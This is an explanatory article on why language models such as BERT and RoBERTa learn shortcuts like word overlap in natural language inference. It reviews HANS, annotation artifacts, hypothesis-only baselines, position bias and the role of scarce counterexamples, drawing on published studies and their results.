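# Why language models learn shortcuts: training data, architecture, pretraining objectives and finetuning

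## What a shortcut is and how its cause can be tested

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when an incidental correlation in it no longer holds. For example, cows in most photographs stand on grass, so an image recognition network can do well in training by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups this and many similar failures under the name "shortcut learning". The paper notes that animals also learn shortcuts, and gives the example of rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were actually smelling the paint.

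Language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text, also have shortcuts. Consider the sentences "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The first does not entail the second, because in the first the actor paid the doctor. But every word of the second appears in the first, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever it finds that much overlap will get the pair wrong. If the second sentence is instead "The actor paid the doctor", the model will answer correctly, but still only because the words overlap.

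Both pairs are examples of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis. The link between word overlap and entailment is a spurious correlation, meaning that it exists in the data but is not part of the task. Who paid whom is a robust feature because it still predicts the answer when the data distribution changes.

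### How training leaves room for a shortcut

Much of the early evidence concerns BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Like most language models since, BERT is pretrained and then finetuned. In pretraining, a model learns from unlabelled text by solving a prediction task called the pretraining objective. BERT learned to fill in masked words and to judge whether one passage follows another. Finetuning trains the pretrained model further on labelled examples, instructions, preferences or rewards. For NLI, the labelled examples usually come from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which has 392,702 training pairs. Crowdworkers read the premise in each pair and wrote the hypothesis.

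Finetuning on labelled examples normally takes the form of empirical risk minimization, which means training a model to minimize its average loss over the training examples. It looks for the parameters

θ* = arg min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an input (here a sentence pair), yᵢ its label, f_θ(xᵢ) the model's output under parameters θ, and N the number of examples. The loss ℓ grows as the output departs from the label. Nothing in the formula refers to the reason behind an answer. If the model is equally confident in both cases, a right answer that comes from overlap lowers the loss exactly as much as one that comes from grammar.

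In MNLI, when all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, the label is usually entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counts 2,158 training pairs with this overlap that are labeled entailment and 261 that are not, so predicting entailment for all of them would be right about 89% of the time. A model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy.

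Geirhos and colleagues built a toy case in which several rules fit the training data. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. When several rules fit the training data, something besides the data must determine which one a network learns, and this is called inductive bias.

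### Testing on a changed distribution

Researchers usually test a model on examples set aside at random before training. The test data then follow the same distribution as the training data, P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X stands for inputs and Y for labels. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on such a test, because the correlation it depends on is in the test set too. Exposing the shortcut requires an out-of-distribution test, where P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y). The change in distribution must break the link between the cue and the answer while leaving the right answer clear to a person.

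McCoy and colleagues designed HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) for this purpose. It targets three rules of thumb that a model might pick up from MNLI. In the table, each rule after the first is a special case of the one above it. The first failing pair is the one about the doctor and the actor. The last two columns give BERT's accuracy after finetuning on MNLI.

| Heuristic | Assumption | Pair on which it wrongly predicts entailment | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
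|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor / The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced / The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran / The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

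The test set has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of thirty sentence templates, and the heuristics give the wrong answer in half of them. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that any noun could plausibly do what any verb described. Otherwise a model could have rejected "The book read the student" as implausible without using the premise. The same BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs but 0% on passives like the doctor and actor example, where the right answer is non-entailment.

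BERT's average score across all six cells is about 55%, close to what either random guessing or blind use of the heuristics would produce. Only the difference between its scores on the two halves distinguishes these explanations.

### Other reasons for a wrong answer

Random errors would be equally common in both halves of HANS, and people's errors roughly are. When McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to 95 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the workers averaged only 76%, so some of the sentences are hard. But they were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the others, so word overlap probably did not cause their errors.

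A model that has memorized its training examples, or learned quirks peculiar to them, does badly on any new example, including new ones from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts between such overfitted rules and the intended solution, because a shortcut works on new examples from the same source but can fail on examples from other sources. Memorization can't be the main explanation of BERT's HANS results, since BERT scored 84% on MNLI pairs it had not seen in training.

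Lack of ability is harder to rule out. Perhaps BERT relies on word overlap because it cannot work out who paid whom. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed finetuning a model that fails a challenge set on a few examples from that set, then testing it again on both the original test set and the challenge set. If the gap between the two closes and the original performance holds, the training data probably lacked something that the model could have learned. If nothing changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. For ESIM, an older NLI network, finetuning on a hundred examples closed over 90% of the gap on a test that disturbs word overlap by adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis, but finetuning barely helped on a test with misspelled words.

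Quick recovery can be misleading, because the model may have learned another shortcut. ESIM also closed the whole gap on a set of numerical reasoning problems after training on a hundred examples, but it got worse on MNLI. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score above 80% on the numerical set, so ESIM very likely learned a new shortcut rather than arithmetic.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested two explanations for BERT's errors on the overlap counterexamples in HANS. Either pretraining did not teach BERT the necessary grammar, or it did but MNLI has too few examples that require it. They added up to 1,215 pairs to MNLI in which the hypothesis swaps the subject and object of the premise. Accuracy on the counterexamples rose from 28%, the average over a hundred ordinary finetuning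 runs, to 73%, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Adding scrambled sentences with random labels did not produce this gain. Accuracy also improved on constructions absent from the added data, such as relative clauses, where it rose from 33% to 83%. This is hard to explain unless BERT already had much of the grammar.

The doctor and actor example is an exception. Adding the swapped pairs to the training data raised accuracy on passives of this kind to only 13%, and adding passive sentences instead left it at 1%. Min and colleagues concluded that BERT may really lack usable knowledge here. BERT can learn the right answers, since it scored 100% throughout when McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like pairs covering all thirty templates. But when they left out either the entailed or the non-entailed passives, it scored 0% on whichever kind was missing, as if it had attached a single label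 to all passive premises. The example therefore illustrates the overlap rule's predictions well, but it is weaker evidence that BERT took a shortcut when it could have done better.

### The causes that Du and colleagues propose

The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2023) is the most widely used account of where shortcuts come from. It traces them to several points in the training pipeline and emphasizes three.

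The first is skewed data, in both pretraining and the labelled sets. Crowdworkers who need to write a sentence that the premise entails often delete words from the premise, which creates the word overlap that a model can exploit. A pattern left by the way people wrote or labelled the examples is called an annotation artifact.

The pretrained model's size and its pretraining objective are also possible causes. If so, a larger BERT, or one pretrained on a different prediction task, might handle the doctor and actor example better after finetuning on the same pairs.

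The last is the finetuning process. Du and colleagues cite evidence that training has a simplicity bias, meaning it tends to find rules based on easily extracted features first. For example, checking whether words recur is easier than working out who did what. They also report that finetuning for longer can improve generalization, which suggests that a model can end up with a different rule from the one it learned early on.

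Despite its broad title, the survey concentrates on models with fewer than a billion parameters that are pretrained and then finetuned, such as BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. A short section near the end covers larger models that work from prompts, such as GPT-3. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested large language models on six types of shortcut and found that these models also relied on them, to varying degrees. We cannot tell from results on BERT whether shortcuts have the same causes in these larger models.

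The survey's conclusion also uses the term "model architecture" loosely. It lists architecture among the causes, but the evidence under that heading concerns model size and pretraining objective. BERT-large has more parameters than BERT-base but the same kind of architecture, and RoBERTa differs from BERT mostly in how it was pretrained. Architecture properly means how a network's parts connect and pass information along. Geirhos and colleagues list it separately from training data, loss function and optimization as a source of inductive bias. In their stars and moons example, the fully connected network used position, which a convolutional network could not have done because it applies the same detector everywhere in an image.

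McCoy and colleagues found a similar hint for language when they compared two networks trained on the same MNLI pairs. SPINN, which receives each sentence's grammatical tree as part of its input, scored 11% on the constituent counterexamples, while ESIM scored 1%. The tree may have helped, but both networks still failed almost completely.

### What counts as evidence of a cause

A factor counts as a cause of a shortcut if changing that factor alone changes how much the model relies on the shortcut. Testing this requires a measure of reliance and a controlled change to the factor, but studies often have only one of these.

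A correlation in the training data does not show that a model relies on it. In MNLI, for example, the odds of contradiction are nearly three times as high when the word "never" is present, but a given model may not use that cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a model uses a cue by editing the input. One language model rewrites a sentence pair to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences, and a second checks that the relation is unchanged. *UNMASK* then measures whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue drops. By this measure, after finetuning on MNLI, BERT depended on nine of ten candidate cues and RoBERTa on six. Both models were finetuned on the same labelled data, so those data alone cannot explain the difference.

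Comparing BERT with RoBERTa can't show what explains the difference between them, because two finished models nearly always differ in several ways. RoBERTa's developers dropped BERT's task of judging whether passages follow one another, changed the masking, and trained on far more text. Any of these changes might be responsible. The same problem applies to RoBERTa-base's lead of around 20% over BERT-base on HANS, which Du and colleagues cite as evidence that pretraining objectives affect shortcut learning.

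Models can also differ by chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, finetuned BERT on MNLI a hundred times, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%. On the passive pairs, no run got above 4%. Someone who compared one run of each of two models could therefore find a sixty-point gap on the swapped pairs caused only by example order and starting weights.

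Pretraining also involves chance, but all hundred runs started from the same pretrained BERT, so the differences between them cannot come from pretraining. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 separately pretrained BERT models so that researchers can distinguish the effects of a training procedure from the quirks of a single model.

The experiment by Min and colleagues comes close to the standard. They held the model and the training procedure fixed, changed only the added examples, and repeated their best condition fifteen times for each number of added examples. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) ran a similar experiment on Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. They finetuned it on MNLI and then on NLI pairs generated by another copy of the model. They sampled one set of these pairs at random and selected another set of the same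 size so that every entailed pair, and no other, had full word overlap. With the selected pairs, accuracy on the overlap counterexamples in HANS fell towards zero. The random sample had no consistent effect of that kind. So the correlation between overlap and entailment can produce the shortcut in a model with well over a billion parameters, at least when the correlation is perfect, which it is not in MNLI.

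A negative result proves less than a positive one. If skewed data and a simplicity bias were each enough to produce the overlap rule, removing only one would change nothing, and neither would appear to be a cause. Even a positive result shows only that one factor matters, not that the others don't.

Outsiders often cannot run the experiment on commercial models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports drops in accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 4 that are consistent with a shortcut learned from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data. The researchers call these results speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2.

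## Label cues created when training examples are written and collected

Du and colleagues list skewed data first among the causes of shortcut learning. It is easiest to study in labelled datasets, because researchers know how people produced the examples. The claim is that people who must write a sentence to fit a given label fall into habits that link certain words and sentence lengths to certain labels, so a model can score well using these links alone, without doing the task. Whether a model that receives the whole input relies on these links is a separate question.

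### Writing a sentence to fit a label

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, used a procedure that MNLI later followed. Crowdworkers read a premise, which in SNLI was a photo caption, and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one definitely not true. Because workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, instead of labeling existing text as in most annotation work, the label could influence their wording.

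Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for that influence in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the true hypothesis, a worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which leaves out the woman's sex and gives a less exact number of people. The hypothesis that might be true says she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", a purpose the caption doesn't mention. The false hypothesis adds the word "not".

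These strategies recur throughout the dataset. Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words, such as "animal" for a dog or "instrument" for a guitar. Neutral ones tend to add details that the caption rarely confirms or rules out, with words like "tall", "sad" and "favorite". Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", because a sleeping person can't be doing almost any of the things a person in a photo might be doing. "Cat" is also associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

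Hypothesis length also differs by label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Entailed hypotheses are probably shorter because annotators tended to write them by deleting words from the premise. The premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs, compared with 0.2% of other pairs.

### Scoring without the premise

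To measure how much these habits reveal about the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier given the hypothesis without the premise. They used fastText, which treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. The label describes a relation between the two sentences, so a classifier given only one should do no better than always choosing the most common label. That would score 34.3% on SNLI, but fastText scored 67.0%. On MNLI's two test sets, fastText scored 53.9% and 52.3%, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

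Gururangan and colleagues describe this as classifying two thirds of SNLI correctly from artifacts, which is a slight overstatement because some of those answers are lucky guesses. If the cues determine the label for some fraction of the examples and the classifier guesses among three labels on the rest, a score of 67% means that the cues determine the label for about half of SNLI. The same calculation gives about three tenths for MNLI.

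The classifier succeeds by combining many weak or rare cues. Each of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI appears in at most 3.2% of contradictions. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) lists such cues as patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed. In SNLI, 99.7% of the training hypotheses containing "Nobody" are contradictions, and 95.6% of those containing "A sad" are neutral. A classifier that received only these patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI, close to fastText's score. The cues are weaker in MNLI, where 77.1% of hypotheses containing "Nobody" are contradictions, which fits MNLI's lower hypothesis-only score.

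### When a word counts as a cue

A word that appears twice, both times in a contradiction, predicts the label perfectly in the data but tells us almost nothing. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a significance test that takes account of both how often a word appears and how uneven its labels are:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word is uninformative. With three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3.

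Suppose 1,000 examples contain a word and 45% of them are contradictions. The excess over 1/3 is 0.117. The standard error, which is the denominator, is √(0.222/1,000), or 0.0149. Dividing gives a z of about 7.8. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI at once, so they divided their 1% significance level by 28,000 to limit false positives. The resulting threshold is a z of about 5, which the word exceeds. If only 100 examples contained the word, the same 45% would give a z of about 2.5, which is below the threshold.

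The test measures how sure we can be that a word is associated with a label, not how useful the word is for predicting it. A word that appears in 100,000 examples would pass if just 34.1% of them had the same label. This is why the words with the highest z for the neutral label in SNLI are "for" and "to", which Gururangan and colleagues' ranking by strength of association would place far below "nobody".

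Gardner and colleagues also modelled how these ties between words and labels arise. In their model, writers draw examples from an unbiased source, but when a word appears with a label that feels wrong for it, they discard the example with probability r and draw again. With two labels, the word keeps all its examples under the favoured label and a fraction 1 − r under the other, so the favoured share is 1/(2 − r). Extending this to three labels gives 1/(3 − 2r), and the 45% in the example corresponds to discarding about 39% of the unfavoured cases. Neither formula depends on the number of examples, so collecting more data in the same way does not change the bias and only makes it easier to detect.

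The number of flagged words is therefore a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer flagged words in SNLI when they kept only 24% of it than in the full dataset. *CKBP v2* (2023), a dataset for testing commonsense reasoning, has only 83 flagged words out of 3,852, which may partly reflect its size.

Choosing this p₀ also means assuming that no single word should tell us anything about the label. This is reasonable for NLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate, but more debatable for film reviews. "Amazing" really is more common in positive reviews, and Gardner and colleagues count the link as spurious only because a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

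### Patterns that begin in the instructions

Some of the workers' habits may have come from the instructions they were given. SNLI's guidelines contained one worked example, about two dogs running through a field. The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction had the pets on a couch. "Animal", "outdoors" and added purposes all became cues in the finished dataset. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the example had primed the writers, but they had no version of SNLI collected without it for comparison.

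In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the same possibility in 14 other datasets, mostly for question answering. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the instruction examples shown to workers. On average, that pattern appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the data that workers then wrote. In MC-TACO, a dataset about time, all three instruction examples on the duration of events began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the collected questions on duration.

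Parmar and colleagues tested whether the examples in MC-TACO's instructions led people to write "how long" or whether people usually ask about duration that way. They had ten graduate students write questions under the instructions, with and without the examples. "How long" accounted for 68% of the questions when the students had examples and 38% when they didn't. For Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell whom a passage refers to, 32% of questions followed the pattern "What is the name" with examples and 8% without. The experiment is small, but it changes only whether the students see examples. It suggests that both explanations are partly right, since the examples made "how long" more common but students often used it without them.

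A repeated question form narrows what a model learns, though it isn't a label cue by itself, because "how long" doesn't reveal the answer. Parmar and colleagues trained a model on only those questions in DROP, a numerical reasoning dataset, that followed the dominant pattern ("How many yards", "How many points" and so on). It scored 75.7 on test questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the others. Training on the full dataset raised the score on the other questions to 78.9 but barely changed the score on those with the pattern, so the full dataset's larger size is unlikely to explain the gain.

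### Where the answers are

In question answering, an answer's position in the passage can be a cue. SQuAD is a dataset in which each answer is a span of words in a passage. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that 28,263 of its 87,599 training answers are in the first sentence, more than in any other position. Part of this skew is unavoidable because some passages are too short to have an answer in a later position, such as the fifth sentence.

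The collection method can make the skew worse. Answers in MS MARCO, a dataset built around search questions, cluster near the start of passages much more than answers in SQuAD do. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, point to a difference in procedure. SQuAD's annotators wrote questions about a single passage, whereas MS MARCO's received a question and ten passages to judge, which may have favoured passages that answered it early. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, annotators who saw one passage at a time chose answers evenly from all parts of it, which supports this explanation.

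Ko and colleagues then trained BERT only on the SQuAD questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage. It scored 85.8 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, on test questions of that kind, but only 12.1 on all others. On the whole test set it scored 37.5, while BERT trained on a random sample of the same size scored 85.1. Shuffling the sentences in the skewed set's passages, which moved the answers without changing any question, raised the score to 81.9, showing that the position of the answers had caused the drop.

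The natural skew did no such damage. BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored 88.7 when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.6 when it wasn't. A third of the answers being in one place is plainly a pattern in the data, but it produced no measurable shortcut. MS MARCO's stronger skew did have an effect. Hofstätter and colleagues cut each passage at a random point and swapped the two parts, which spread the answers evenly. Three models trained to rank the original passages became substantially less accurate on the rearranged ones. Models trained on rearranged passages did equally well on both versions, so the awkward cut can't be the main reason for the drop. (Some of a model's preference for certain positions may come from its architecture, which a later section covers.)

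### When language models write the examples

Developers now often use language models in place of crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. They trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each set and on a matching portion of the human data. The table gives the accuracy of two such classifiers, one that adds up evidence from individual words and one based on BERT. The last column gives the share of 300 sampled labels that Proebsting and Poliak agreed with.

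| Who wrote the hypotheses | Individual words | BERT | Labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7b | 80% | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama-2 70b | 85% | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's labels were at least as accurate as the crowdworkers', yet its hypotheses almost always revealed the label, so mislabelled examples cannot explain the cues. The model wrote correct but repetitive sentences. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, whereas "sleeping", the most common cue for contradiction in the human data, appears 1,747 times across the same number of pairs.

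Proebsting and Poliak (2025) measured this concentration in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, an extended version of the study. A classifier given only ten words as input scored above 60% on each of the model-written sets, but on the human set it did barely better than always choosing the most common label.

A likely reason is that SNLI had many writers and each of these datasets had only one. Gardner and colleagues argue that adding annotators dilutes personal habits but not shared ones. Using several language models might then help less than it seems, because their habits overlap. A BERT classifier trained on Llama-2's hypotheses scored 81% on GPT-4's. One trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on human ones. Priming also affects language models. "Someone" and "catch", two words that signal the neutral label in Llama-2's hypotheses, both come from the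 example in the prompt.

Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered, and careful curation could reduce these cues. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a more recent dataset that tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, offers only weak evidence of having avoided them. It reports that two models with 27 billion parameters scored between 21% and 29% without the premise, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. But the models were general-purpose assistants that apparently hadn't been trained on the dataset's hypotheses, so they had no opportunity to learn which words go with which label there. The scores are also F1 scores, and if they average over the three labels, a model that answered "neutral" to everything, a sensible choice without a premise, would get about 17% however many cues the data contained.

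### Does a model with the full input use the cues?

A hypothesis-only classifier can learn only from cues in the hypothesis. A model that also receives the premise can also use the relationship between the two sentences, so the hypothesis-only baseline doesn't show how much that model relies on the cues.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models given both sentences still rely on artifacts. They split the SNLI test set into examples that fastText, given only the hypothesis, got right and examples it got wrong. ESIM, given both sentences, scored 92.6% on the first group and 71.3% on the second. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But a model that copied fastText's answers would have scored 0% on the second group, so ESIM must have used the premise a great deal. Some of the gap between its two scores may exist because the second group is harder for any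 reader.

*HypoNLI* provides a better test because it changes the training data. Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained models on SNLI after removing either the examples with strong cue patterns or the same number of examples at random. On hard test examples, where every cue pattern points to a wrong label, the ESIM model's accuracy was 64.2% after random removal and 68.8% after cue removal. On easy examples, where the cues point to the right label, its accuracy was 97.2% after random removal and 88.2% after cue removal. Removing the cues therefore reduced the gap between easy and hard examples from 33.0 to 19.4 percentage points, which suggests that cues in the training data caused part of it.

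Srikanth and Rudinger made the objection directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took examples that a partial-input classifier got right and edited the rest of the input so that the correct label changed. A model trained on full inputs often switched to the new label despite the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this approach to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from examples in a prompt. It found that some models do rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

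The two findings are compatible, because a cue can shift a model's confidence without determining its answer. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a model finetuned on SNLI. Words with a high z for entailment raised the model's probability of entailment by 14.7 percentage points more than words with a low z did. But one-word inputs are unnatural, so the model might treat the same words differently in a sentence.

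*UNMASK* avoids that problem by editing cues out of real examples. On MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava found that removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points. Shortening hypotheses that were much longer than their premises lowered the probability of neutral by about 11 points, and reducing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. These effects are moderate, as one would expect from models that use both the premise and the cues.

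The cue most strongly linked to its label in the data was a word like "always" in the premise paired with one like "never" in the hypothesis. The odds of contradiction were ten times higher with this cue, but the test did not show that BERT or RoBERTa relied on it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a strong correlation need not become a shortcut. They may be right, but the average drop they report for this cue is 7.4 points, similar to the drop for negation. The cue occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to establish an effect.

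When several cues occur in the same example, *UNMASK* removes them together, so each measured effect is an upper bound on what one cue contributes. Of 100 accepted edits that were checked, 94 kept the correct label. *UNMASK* can test only cues that a short piece of code can detect, so it cannot test topic or style.

On film reviews, BERT did not depend on any of the 13 sentiment-word cues that Ravuru and Srivastava could check. They regard this as the right result, since sentiment words are part of what the task measures. But an edit that removes "superb" and keeps the review positive has to leave or add other positive words, so BERT may still judge reviews by counting such words.

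## Too few examples that contradict the shortcut

Even when a cue predicts the label well, a model can learn the exceptions if the training data include enough counterexamples, meaning examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A cue that predicts the label too well and a shortage of counterexamples are therefore separate faults that a dataset can have.

Suppose a cue points to the right label 99% of the time. A dataset with 1,000 instances of the cue has 10 counterexamples, and one with a million has 10,000. The correlation is equally strong in both, but a model is much more likely to learn the exceptions from the second. More data of the same kind can therefore help, even though Gardner and colleagues showed that it leaves the bias unchanged.

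### When the data fit both rules

If a robust rule gets all N training examples right and a shortcut fails only on k counterexamples, their training accuracies differ by k/N. When k is zero, which of the two rules the model learns depends only on inductive bias.

Even a small linear model can rely on a shortcut when no training example contradicts it. Let the model predict w_r·r + w_s·s, where r is a robust feature and s is a shortcut feature. If the only training example has r = 1, s = 2 and a target of 1, any weights with w_r + 2w_s = 1 fit it exactly. The weights with the smallest sum of squares are w_r = 0.2 and w_s = 0.4, so the shortcut supplies 0.8 of the prediction because its value is larger. Gradient descent from zero reaches the same weights here, and a later section gives the calculation for neural networks. Adding one counterexample, with r = 0, s = 2 and a target of 0, leaves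 w_r = 1 and w_s = 0 as the only exact fit.

Deleting s from the input would also work in this case, but it isn't a general remedy. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) describes a linear model with two robust features and one training example, where removing the spurious feature increases the error. Even without that feature, the data don't determine the weights on the robust features.

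The d yes-or-no features that describe a text can combine in 2^d ways. When d is large, a random sample will almost never contain two texts that differ in just one feature. As Gardner and colleagues point out, the data then rarely show whether changing that feature would change the label, so a learner that favours simple rules can learn one that ignores the feature.

When counterexamples exist but are rare, even an ideal learner leans on the cue. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive by how much for a task with two labels, assuming that the cue and the relevant content are independent once the label is fixed:

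log-odds of label 1 = log-odds from the relevant content + λ(s), where λ(s) = log [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)]

Suppose the cue appears in 10% of examples with label 1 and 1% of those with label 0. The cue then multiplies the odds of label 1 by ten. If a text contains the cue and the rest of its content favours neither label, the probability of label 1 is 91%. If the rest favours label 0 by a hundred to one, the text is still classified correctly. Halving the number of label 0 examples that contain the cue doubles the factor. With no such examples, the factor is infinite, and the formula gives no answer for a text that combines the cue with content typical of label 0. Matton and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every combination of cue and label occurs in training.

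Real models face a harder problem than this ideal learner, because they must also find out from the counterexamples what the relevant content is.

### What happens when counterexamples disappear

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) looked for counterexamples in two large datasets. In MNLI they found 727 non-entailed pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 261, presumably with a stricter criterion. The other dataset, Quora Question Pairs, asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Questions that use the same words in a different order usually mean the same thing, as in "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?". Tu and colleagues found only 247 exceptions among about 364,000 pairs. PAWS, a test set for this shortcut, includes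 exceptions such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?".

They finetuned each model for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, and averaged five runs. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test data and on the two challenge sets.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
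| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Without pretraining, BERT did no better on HANS than it would have by relying only on word overlap. Pretraining helped a great deal on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS.

To find out why pretrained models did better on HANS, Tu and colleagues ranked MNLI's non-entailed pairs by word overlap and gradually removed them, starting with the highest. Accuracy on HANS fell as more pairs were removed. Once 6.4% of the training data was gone, most pretrained models scored about as badly as models without pretraining, while removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference. Pretraining had helped the models learn from MNLI's counterexamples, but they still needed those counterexamples in the training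 data.

That 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap, so pairs with partial overlap probably helped too. The experiment also can't fully separate the two faults, because each removal both strengthens the correlation and reduces the number of counterexamples.

The kind of counterexample matters as well as the number. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) finetuned models on MNLI and tested them on non-entailed pairs with high overlap from both MNLI and HANS. RoBERTa-large got 93.6% of the MNLI pairs right but only 56.2% of the HANS pairs. BERT-base got 82.5% and 12.9%. A model that relied only on overlap would have failed on both sets. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "probably", so the counterexamples missing from MNLI are mostly of those kinds. Tu and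 colleagues' results fit this explanation. Of the 727 pairs, 85% belong to HANS's broadest category, lexical overlap, and RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on that category but 63.9% on subsequences.

Models also take longer to learn from counterexamples than from other examples. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but on HANS it kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. In earlier work with a shorter training run, BERT-base scored 53.8% on HANS, compared with 62.5% here. Developers who stop training when ordinary accuracy levels off will therefore tend to get a model that relies more on the shortcut.

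Training on several tasks at once helped most on PAWS, where counterexamples were scarcest. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS, with a separate final classifier for each dataset. Its accuracy on PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%, and RoBERTa-base's rose from 42.6% to 51.7% with the same training. When MNLI was the main task, adding other datasets raised BERT-base's score on HANS from 62.5% to 68.2% but didn't help RoBERTa-base.

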